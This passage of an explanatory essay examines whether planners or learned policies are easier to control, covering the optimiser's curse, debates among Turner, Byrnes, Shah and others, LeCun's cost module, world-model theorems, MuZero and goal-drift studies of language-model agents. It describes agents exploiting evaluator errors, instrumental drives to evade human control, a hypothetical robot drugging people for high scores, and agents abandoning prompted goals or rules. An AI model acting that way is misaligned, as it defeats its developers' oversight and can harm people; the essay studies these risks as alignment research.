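With 10,000 plans to choose from, the chosen plan scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. The gap between score and value has grown from 1.8 to 2.7, but the plan is also better than before. Under these assumptions, more search still helps, and developers only need to remember that the score is inflated.

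That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. The table compares normal errors with two other kinds that also have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but produce extreme values more often. The tails of the Laplace distribution shrink exponentially. Those of Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to standard deviation 1, shrink more slowly still, as a power of the error's size. True values are standard normal in every case.

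| Distribution of errors | Best of 100 plans | Best of 10,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Scores 3.5, worth 1.8 | Scores 5.4, worth 2.7 | Scores 6.9, worth 3.4 |
| Laplace | Scores 3.9, worth 1.4 | Scores 7.1, worth 1.4 | Scores 10.4, worth 1.4 |
| Student's t | Scores 4.2, worth 1.3 | Scores 17.5, worth 0.3 | Scores 81, worth 0.06 |

With Laplace errors, the winner's true value levels off at √2, however many plans the agent considers. With t-distributed errors, more search makes the outcome worse. A score of 81 almost always comes from an enormous error, so the winner is hardly better than a plan picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. For a large score s, the average true value is about 4/s.

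Turner and Baker in effect claim that evaluators of open-ended plans make errors like those in the last row. The blackboard trick, which turns an 8 into 10 million, is an extreme case. The mathematics does not determine which row describes a particular reward model or world model. It also assumes that plans are drawn independently, which is not how real planners work. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws each new batch of plans close to the highest-scoring plans in the previous batch. If similar plans share an error, the search moves towards it. Researchers have measured this failure in planners with learned world models.

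Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each score towards the value expected before seeing it. If every score is equally reliable, this corrects the expectations, but the same plan still scores highest. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Plan A scores 3 with a normal error whose standard deviation is 1, and plan B scores 4 with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2. Shrinking reduces A's score to 1.5 and B's to 0.8, so A is the better choice.

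Turner and Baker reply that the remedy depends on correct estimates of uncertainty, and that a wide search will find plans for which those estimates are wrong. If the agent mistakenly gave B's error a standard deviation of 1, B's score would shrink only to 2 and the agent would choose B.

Turner and Baker are also sceptical of improving the grader alongside the actor. They doubt that checking a plan is easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to exploit it. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans, would search less aggressively, but they ask which distribution of plans it should start from.

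### What LeCun's cost module might reward

Byrnes raises similar problems with LeCun's architecture in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's 2022 position paper, which Byrnes examines, describes the agent's cost module in more detail. One half of the module, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed by design and rates the discomfort of each current or predicted state with a single number. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun gives no formula for the intrinsic cost, but he suggests that a robot might find low battery power, damaging heat and human pain unpleasant, and new experiences, human company, praise and other people's joy pleasant.

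Byrnes argues that several of these drives would work against human control. If a robot is built to avoid running out of power and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into doing so or, better still, to secure a power supply it can use without anyone's permission. An aversion to pain gives it a similar reason to prevent people from hurting it, and curiosity gives it a reason to avoid people who might keep it from anything new. These are examples of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Removing the three drives would not be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives.

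Byrnes thinks that treating the agent kindly would not solve the problem either. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be good colleagues, but most also have an innate concern for others. A person without that concern may cooperate only while it benefits them. LeCun's agent would need a version of this concern in its cost module, and nobody yet knows how to write that part. Some mechanism in the human brain produces the concern, but how it works is an open question.

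Because LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, Byrnes has to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counted negatively. The developers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

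Suppose the robot straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, and they keep thanking it in their delirium. The network might give this scene the maximum score for interaction, joy, company and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes sees no strong reason to believe that the robot would avoid all plans like this, though he does not conclude that it would necessarily pursue this one.

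His more general concern is that the frozen network and the critic would both have to score situations unlike any in their training, and that the agent would choose those situations. Suppose the robot watches films of happy people because they trigger the frozen network, and then starts making its own. While editing, it might find that certain textures produce extremely good scores and watch the result on a loop. LeCun fixes the intrinsic cost to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting, but the agent can still search for inputs that the frozen network scores wrongly.

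The critic has a similar problem when the agent considers a plan that would change the world in some new way, for example by inventing a technology. If the critic wrongly predicts a very low cost for one strange plan, the agent's search will tend to find that plan, and the agent will mistake the critic's error for an excellent solution.

A reader of the critique pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this was possible but asked how an immutable module would still interpret those states correctly as training changed them. Everitt and colleagues found the same difficulty with rewards based on beliefs.

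Roman Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposed adding an "altruism controller" to LeCun's H-JEPA design. The controller would track how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving power might normally dominate when the robot plans an arm movement, while people's happiness dominates when it plans its day. If a plan for the day were unusually selfish, the robot would plan again at a higher level or reconfigure the network that proposes plans.

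Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail. The controller is another evaluator, and if the robot keeps replanning until the controller stops rejecting its plans, it may end up with a selfish plan that the controller fails to detect. He also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines, though he admits that people disagree about those standards. Byrnes responded that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

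### Training values into the agent

Turner prefers to have training shape the agent's values directly, without giving it the aim of satisfying an evaluator. He thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active only in some situations, and calls this collection a *shard*. A person who values candy might pick it up when they see it, plan a trip to buy some when they're hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. None of these influences has to be perfect, and someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like candy.

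To get an AI that makes diamonds, Turner would start with a pretrained model and reward it whenever it collects a diamond. He hopes this would produce a diamond shard, which would use the model's knowledge and planning ability. In a rough code sketch, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing and draws five possible changes at a time from its world model. It adopts a change if it predicts that more diamonds will result, and stops when it finds no more improvements.

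This agent still compares predicted outcomes, so Turner has to explain why it would not exploit its own mistakes. His answer is that it can think about how it plans. Charles Foster, another researcher in the discussion, observed that a simple planner predicts what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it generated its plans by a given method. An agent that predicted the effects of its planning method could foresee that an exhaustive search would turn up a plan that fools it. Being fooled would mean fewer diamonds, so an agent that valued diamonds would avoid searching that way, though it might still make mistakes.

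If Turner is right, imperfect values are much safer than an imperfect evaluator, because the agent doesn't search for weak points in its own values. But his proposal gives up much of what makes planners attractive. As with a model-free policy, developers would have no separate objective to read or replace. They would have to study the agent's behaviour or interpret the network to infer what the diamond shard had become.

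### Where the right values would come from

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked how the mother is supposed to make her son care about hard work in the first place. Turner answered that it must be possible, since some people do care about it. He suggested giving the boy praise and sweets while he works hard, and telling him why.

Rohin Shah argued that this could easily produce an "almost-value-child", a boy who values challenging work for its own sake, so he keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. A diamond-making AI could go wrong in the same way. If its trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it, the AI may come to value making pictures. If they reward it for producing pretty, transparent rocks, it might later fill the universe with quartz.

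Turner replied that values do not have to be perfect, and that losing one influence would not make the agent abandon diamonds. Shah agreed about missing influences but worried about wrong ones. A value for pictures of diamonds would direct all of the agent's planning towards pictures, even if the agent never searched for errors in an evaluator. So Turner's scheme needs a correct training signal, just as a planner needs a correct evaluator. Turner can still point out that trainers only have to judge what the agent does during training, whereas a planner's evaluator has to judge every plan the agent ever considers.

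Shah disagreed that this makes evaluators hopeless. He argued that a grader only has to be good enough that the agent it grades cannot exploit it. The grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and could reject any plan that would make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. An agent with its own values would need similar caution. Suppose an AI that values diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that introduces some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be and still count as one. Since even a tiny saving is worth a great deal across all its factories, its search for efficiency tests the limits of its own concept of a diamond. Shah saw no clear difference between this and an actor that tests the limits of its grader.

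Byrnes, despite his criticism of LeCun, also thought Turner had drawn the line in the wrong place. He thought human brains choose plans in roughly the way Turner warns against, using the feeling that something is a good idea as the grader, and he doubted that anyone could build human-level AI without something similar. He agreed that disaster is likely when a simple, fixed grader faces an enormous range of plans. But an agent that values diamonds values them as it understands them, and its developers may understand them differently. If so, the developers will think the agent has exploited a loophole when it has found an excellent way to make what it calls diamonds. Byrnes argued that Turner's account appears free of conflict only because it leaves out the developers.

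Shah read the loop of proposed changes in Turner's code as a standard planner optimising the output of a diamond evaluator, and asked what would have to change to turn it into a grader optimizer. Turner maintained that the loop uses the evaluator to find diamonds and does not treat a high evaluation as the goal. He later admitted that he was still somewhat confused about how to define the distinction. Until someone defines it, developers cannot tell from a planner's code whether his objection applies.

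Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was more concerned about what developers would use in place of planning. They will want to use planning if it works, and he knew of no equally powerful algorithm that could safely replace it. Refusing to build planners would help only if networks trained end to end did not learn to plan on their own, and if either AI could do without planning or people could agree not to use it. Turner said he had no way to keep the benefits of search without the risks, and accepted that value-child would be deadly with the wrong values.

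## The case that the architecture settles less than it seems

Christiano worried that networks trained end to end might learn to plan on their own. Supporters of the third position go further and expect any sufficiently capable agent to end up with a model of the world, some ability to search and a large stock of habits, however its developers built it. If they are right, the label "planner" or "model-free policy" is a poor guide to how well people can control an agent.

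*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls planners direct optimisers and calls policies amortised optimisers because most of a policy's computation happens during training. A single agent can combine the two, as AlphaGo does.

### The world model inside a capable policy

Developers can train a policy without giving it a world model, but the policy may have to learn one anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn one if it takes a goal as an input and can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals.

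The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the odds of each outcome of an action in a given state never change. The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. Its goals consist of sub-goals, such as being in the kitchen at the next step or reaching the office eventually. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve one after another. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer, and the agent succeeds by completing either.

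The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but its *failure rate*, δ (delta), limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. Researchers call such a limit a regret bound. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose the door between the hall and the kitchen sticks, so that going north from the hall works only 70% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can work it out from the delivery robot's choices. With the robot in the hall, the researcher gives it a goal with two alternatives:

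- Move east first, then try the kitchen door 10 times and get through at most r times.
- Move west first, then try the kitchen door 10 times and get through more than r times.

The robot returns to the hall after each attempt, and its first move shows which alternative it chose. The chance of getting through at most 6 times is 35%, and at most 7 times is 62%. A perfect agent therefore goes west when r is 6 and east when r is 7. It would switch at a different number if the door worked less than about 65% or more than about 74% of the time, so the researcher knows that the true figure lies between those two. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 70, which narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

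An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong number, but only where the alternatives have similar chances of success. If δ is 0.5, it can choose an alternative at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. This leaves the researcher with a wider range.

The same procedure works for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ of each true probability p satisfies

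|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal that requires ten attempts at the door has a depth of 21, because the first move is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two: trying the door and getting the required result. For a door that works 70% of the time, the formula gives the following limits on the error.

| Attempts at the door | Goal depth | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
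|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.046 |

The limit shrinks with the square root of the depth, so goals have to be about 100 times as deep to cut it to a tenth. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain an accurate model if it achieves that rate on very deep goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If all the robot's goals concern where it will be after its next move, it needs to know that north is the best way to reach the kitchen, but not how often the door opens. It would go north whether the door opened 70% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

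They also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank with goal depth at the rate the theorem would predict.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, δ has to be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two door goals would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

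The theorem weakens one argument for planners, that developers can check the world model when a robot keeps pushing against a locked door. Developers could in principle do the same with a policy by giving it well-chosen goals. They would need the variant of the theorem that Richens and colleagues describe, which recovers an agent's beliefs, even false ones, assuming the agent acts competently by those beliefs. The process would be slow, since even the 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. It might also reveal little about rare events. With δ at 0.1 and 100 attempts, the formula allows an estimate anywhere from 0 to about 2% for an event that happens 1% of the time.

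None of this reveals the agent's goal. A planner starts with a world model and a goal and works out what to do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Richens and colleagues start with a policy and a goal and recover the world model, so the researcher has to know the goal already. If an agent did everything researchers requested during testing but would later pursue something else, the procedure would recover an accurate world model without revealing the other goal. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains knowledge of the world, not that the agent uses that knowledge to plan.

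### Turning a planner into a policy

Conversely, developers can record what a planner chooses in many situations and train a policy to make the same choices without searching. This is called *distillation*, and it is useful for machines that have to act quickly.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, then trained a network to predict the resulting 15 billion or so estimates. The largest version plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without considering the opponent's replies. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization alone can't explain this rating,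 because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

The network was still weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. In a tournament among chess programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. With that gap, the weaker player scores about 9% of the points on average.

A distilled policy inherits the planner's goal but, like the model-free delivery policy, has no objective that developers can rewrite. To change its goal, developers can give the planner a new objective and distil the planner again. This requires no new human judgements but may require a lot of computing. Without parallel processing, Stockfish would have taken 8,864 days to produce the chess estimates.

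Planners in turn depend on learned policies. MuZero's policy network, for example, guides its search. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2022) measured this dependence with a simulated humanoid robot that had to move into one target pose after another. A good agent scores about 730 on this task. A planner with a perfect simulator scored 11 when it started from random actions. A policy that had learned typical movements but had no information about the target scored 36 by itself. When the planner started from that policy's suggestions, it scored 178.

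Byravan and colleagues also distilled planners into policies without losing performance, but only by training each policy both to imitate the planner's actions and to earn reward. Policies that learned from the planner's experience through reinforcement learning alone did not reliably perform well without planning.

A policy's training data affects how easily developers can change the agent's goal later. In *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026), a robot's tree search produces training data for a policy, which then suggests actions for the next round of search. The policy trains on every feasible action the search finds, and a separate value function ranks the suggestions by their chance of success. Training the policy only on the steps of successful plans made later searches less successful, and would also have put more of the goal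 into the policy. A policy that mainly suggests feasible actions should remain useful when the goal changes, although developers would have to retrain the value function.

A single network can even perform the functions of all the components. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning. In one version, an ordinary program ran Monte Carlo tree search on these predictions and reached grandmaster level at chess. In another, the model learned to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move, with no outside program. Developers can still query the model separately about where a move leads and how good it is, but the same 2.7 billion weights produce both answers, so correcting one may change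 the other.

### Agents that receive their goal in a prompt

Today's leading agents, language models that write software, use computers and carry out long projects, are hard to classify. They learn end to end, first by predicting text and then often by reinforcement learning, with no separate objective function to score their options. Yet they plan in text and take their goal from a person's prompt. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes planning and checking as common in current agent systems, but warns that an agent may not follow its plan reliably and that a check may come only after a lot of wasted work.

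A prompt resembles a planner's objective because developers can read and edit it. But a planner's program applies the objective to every plan it considers, whereas a language model has only learned to act on prompts, and it learned other tendencies at the same time.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found such a mixture in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They gave it a map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. From the model's internal activity, they could reconstruct some of its upcoming moves and a rough map that was right for about 70% of squares. On average, 58% of the model's poor moves would have been good ones if the reconstructed map had been correct. Those moves looked more like mistakes about the grid than failures to pursue the goal.

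The model also had a habit that conflicted with its prompt. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its poor moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep to the goal in a prompt. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its *system prompt*, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set the goal of maximising profit. Stakeholders sent messages urging it to reduce emissions instead, and it couldn't do both. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced this test, such pressure increased drift in every agent. In the 2026 study, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

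The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its objective. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued as GPT-4o-mini had, even though the system prompt still told them to maximise profit. Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently across the study's investment tests. Behaviour therefore only partly follows an objective set in a prompt, because the agent's earlier actions, or another agent's, can outweigh the prompt.

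Prompts are a better way to change the goal without retraining. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make them minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually succeeded. The delivery planner would not have this problem, because it scores each new plan with its current objective, regardless of its past actions.

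Developers can set a goal in ordinary language, but they have to be explicit. When GPT-5-mini took over from GPT-4o-mini, it fully kept to the profit goal only after the prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. An agent may also understand its goal but make only a partial effort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models did not use their full abilities on their assigned task, especially when they had to gather information.

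Finding a model's objective takes more than reading its prompt, because training gives the model preferences that the prompt doesn't mention. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule and put comments in the code that argued against it. One rule was to make payment software faster by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of 12 tasks it was breaking the rule in every run. It was much less likely to abandon a rule that favoured security when the comments argued for speed. Many people would prefer the safer code, but the agent stopped following the objective the developer had written.

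More capable models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the failure rates may be out of date, but the design is the same. If a newer model follows its prompt more reliably, that is because of its training, and developers still have to test whether it does.

### Goals that may never separate from habits

A language model's learned preferences may not amount to a single objective that someone could find. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search and relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower analysis. According to the essay, networks are likely to contain a similar collection of shortcuts, some of which resemble parts of a search, because a network with a fixed number of layers has little room to repeat one step many times. This limit matters less when a model can write out its reasoning,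 and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence of search inside an agent built without a planner.

Rohin Shah raised a similar possibility in response to Hubinger and colleagues, who had described learned agents that search for ways to achieve an objective. He thought training might instead produce agents with broad abilities but no separate objective. People were his example: someone may intend to start a family and later decide to devote their life to public service, and it is hard to name one fixed goal behind both choices. If an agent were like this, developers who searched its weights for an objective to replace might not find one.

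Wei Dai replied that developers might be able to use tools that inspect and verify networks during training to force a network into two clean parts, an objective and the abilities that serve it. Shah agreed that human designers might produce something tidier than evolution did, but he suspected that the messy kind of agent would be more efficient, and he didn't know whether the tidy kind would be safer. Dai saw a danger in the messy kind, because an agent that could change its objective might also stop following rules it had always followed.

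The balance between search and habit may still matter even if every capable agent has both. *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), an earlier version of the essay on the two kinds of optimiser, argues that a planner with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily different from anything it has done before. Its past behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it will do next. Developers can sometimes measure how much an agent depends on search by turning the search off. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search and 1777 when its policy network chose the moves alone.

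## Is the objective really in a known place?

The case for planners depends on developers knowing where the objective is. In the delivery robot that checks all 64 three-move plans, the objective is one line of code. More capable planners often learn the functions they use to judge plans, so there may be no single line that states the objective. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, searches before every move, but several networks together determine how it rates moves.

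### Inside MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without knowing the rules in advance. It also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari video games. It uses five learned functions:

| Function | What it produces | What it learns from |
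|---|---|---|
| Representation | A latent state from recent observations | Errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies |
| Dynamics | The next latent state after an action | The same errors |
| Reward | The immediate reward for an action | Rewards the agent received |
| Value | The total future reward from a latent state | Rewards over the next few steps, plus the search's estimate of the rest |
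| Policy | A probability for each action | How often the search tried each action |

To train them, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs its model through the actions the agent really took, and compares the predictions with the record. It does this for the current step and the next five, and minimises the sum

Σ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ], for k from 0 to 5

where rᵏ, vᵏ and pᵏ are the reward, value and policy it predicts k steps ahead. The three terms measure how far these are from the reward the agent received (u), an estimate of its return (z), and the share of the search that went to each action (π). The full loss also includes a small penalty on large weights.

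The reward, value and policy terms in MuZero's training loss all carry information about the goal. The rewards define it, the returns add up the rewards, and the search that trains the policy relies on both. In board games, MuZero leaves out the reward term because the only reward comes at the end of the game. The chess version's reward output is therefore untrained, and a developer who looked for the objective there would not find it.

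When MuZero acts, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search over latent states. At each node it follows the action a for which

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

is largest. Q(s, a) averages the results of earlier simulations, each of which adds the predicted rewards along a path to the predicted value of the state at its end. N counts visits, as in ordinary tree search, and c is about 1.25. The new element is P(s, a), the probability that the policy gives the action. It serves as a policy prior, shrinking the exploration bonus for actions that the policy considers unlikely.

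The policy's probabilities can keep the search from trying a move that a new goal would favor. After training on trips to the office, the delivery robot's policy gave east a probability of 0.97 in the hall and north only 0.01. Suppose a MuZero-style robot in the hall has simulated east 49 times and north never. North's bonus is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09, and its Q is still 0. East's bonus is 1.25 × 0.97 × 7/50 = 0.17, and its Q cannot be negative, because MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1. East therefore has the higher total, and the 50th simulation goes east too. MuZero ran 50 simulations per decision in Atari games. With that budget, the robot would choose its move without having simulated north, no matter how highly a new objective scored the storeroom.

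### Replacing only the reward function

Even if the search looks in the right direction, the reward function contributes little to the score. MuZero's discount rate in Atari games is 0.997. If a reward of 1 arrives at every step forever, the first five steps supply 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%, of the discounted return, and the value function supplies the other 98.5%.

MuZero looks five steps ahead in training, and its search can go deeper. But each simulation adds only one state to the tree, so 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead. Even at that depth, the predicted rewards would make up only 14% of the total.

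Suppose a robot guards the office and earns 1 for every step it spends there. It plans five moves ahead and uses a value function for everything after that. The developers now want it to guard the storeroom, four moves away, so they replace the reward function and leave the value function alone. If the robot stays in the office, it predicts no reward for five steps, after which the old value function adds 0.997⁵ × 333 = 328.4. If it leaves, it predicts rewards on the fourth and fifth steps, which are worth 2.0 together. What the value function adds to this depends on the building:

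- If the storeroom door locks behind the robot, the old value function gives the storeroom 0, because a robot there could never get back to the office. Leaving scores 2.0 and staying scores 328.4. The robot would have to plan 234 moves ahead before leaving scored higher.
- If the robot can come and go freely, the old value function gives the storeroom almost as much as the office. Leaving scores 327.4, so the robot still stays, but only just. With six moves of lookahead it would leave.

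Replacing the reward function can therefore work when the new goal is close and the choice is easy to reverse. It fails for choices whose consequences extend beyond the search horizon, which are often the choices people most want to control.

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, explains in general terms why this happens. An agent that plans with a learned value function pursues whatever that function rates highest at the moment of choosing. Reward affects the choice only by shaping that function during training. MuZero's search uses learned predictions of reward and never the actual reward, so changing only the actual reward would leave the guard robot in the office.

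Developers could retrain the value function and the policy along with the reward function. They might not need new trips through the building, because a version of MuZero called Reanalyze reruns its search on old recordings with its latest networks and trains on the results. The recordings would have to include the storeroom, and developers would have to replace the old rewards in them with new ones. They would still be retraining the agent, though this may take less work than training one from scratch.

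### A world model built around the old goal

In MuZero, the reward, value and policy functions are obvious places to look for a goal. The goal also influences the representation and dynamics functions, but that influence is harder to see. MuZero's training only requires a latent state to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies, not to describe the world.

Researchers call this aim *value equivalence*. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it predicts the correct value for each of them, whether or not its latent states resemble anything real. This saves effort because a robot's model doesn't have to predict details like the pattern on the carpet. But which details matter depends on the reward. If the robot's only goal is to reach the office, a lock on the storeroom door doesn't affect the value, so the model can omit it. If the goal later changes to reaching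 the storeroom, the lock matters, but a new reward function can't recover information missing from the latent state.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, found signs of such losses. They trained a separate network to turn MuZero's latent states back into images. In Chaser, a maze game, the current latent state gave the precise position of the player's character, but the states MuZero predicted five steps ahead did not. When they also trained MuZero to reconstruct the image, its predicted states kept the position.

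In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence even for its original goal. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. The predictions were nearly exact for very short sequences, but errors grew as the sequences got longer, even for the agent's usual behaviour.

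The model's error tended to be larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. He and colleagues tested this by ranking every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four in the others, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

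To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search could explore any path. They also removed the value function and scored each path by continuing it with random actions inside the model. Planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. Performance recovered when they restored the prior, partly because the prior kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

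The prior hides the model's weaknesses as long as the goal stays the same. A new goal may require actions that the old policy rarely took, which are the ones the model predicts worst. Developers who retarget such a planner can't assume that its world model is still good enough, even if it performed very well before.

### How much of the behaviour comes from search

If most of MuZero's skill came from searching when it acts, developers could hope to redirect most of its behaviour by changing the search's objective. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured how much search contributed on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, video games and controlling simulated bodies. They set an untrained policy's score at 0% and the full MuZero's at 100%.

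An agent that looked only one step ahead in training, and didn't search when acting, reached a median of 46.7%. Using deeper search only to calculate training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. An agent that did both reached 90.3%, even though it chose actions from the policy network alone after training. Search after training accounted for the rest, and it helped a good deal in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but added little in most of the other tasks.

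MuZero distils its own planner into its policy as it learns, much as researchers distilled Stockfish into a chess network. By the end of training, the policy can largely determine which moves MuZero makes. That policy was trained for the old objective, and changing the search's objective does not retrain it.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried a breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. They attribute this to the value function, which had learned mainly from situations the agent's own policy led to and seems to have been inaccurate in others. In Sokoban, a search just deep enough to compare the five available actions did substantially worse than the policy alone.

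These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that planning performed substantially better than the policy alone throughout training. They also blamed the learned model, because planning worked far better with a perfect simulator. When Hamrick and colleagues used a perfect simulator in an otherwise normal search, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points.

Much of the conflict comes from what each group measured. For their tests of the model, He and colleagues removed the value function, so the search depended entirely on the model and a perfect simulator made a large difference. Hamrick and colleagues kept the value function, which reduces the need for long predictions but adds errors that no simulator can correct. They also tested finished agents, whose policies had already learned much of what they could from search, while He and colleagues followed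 agents from the start of training. The two groups also used different tasks. Neither result suggests that search would work well far from the behaviour the agent learned in training.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model. Tree search averages many predicted values. In Go, some predictions were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than the individual predictions. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within limits. More search kept improving play in Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations.

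### New levels and new tasks

A planner may adapt well to new surroundings without adapting to new goals. Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on both. They tested new surroundings with Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. After training on 500 levels of each game, MuZero scored 0.50 out of 1 on levels it had never seen. A model-free agent with the same network design scored 0.36. Adding a world model to that agent, without using it to plan, raised its score to 0.45, so part of MuZero's advantage came from learning to predict. With extra training to predict its own future latent states, MuZero reached 0.64.

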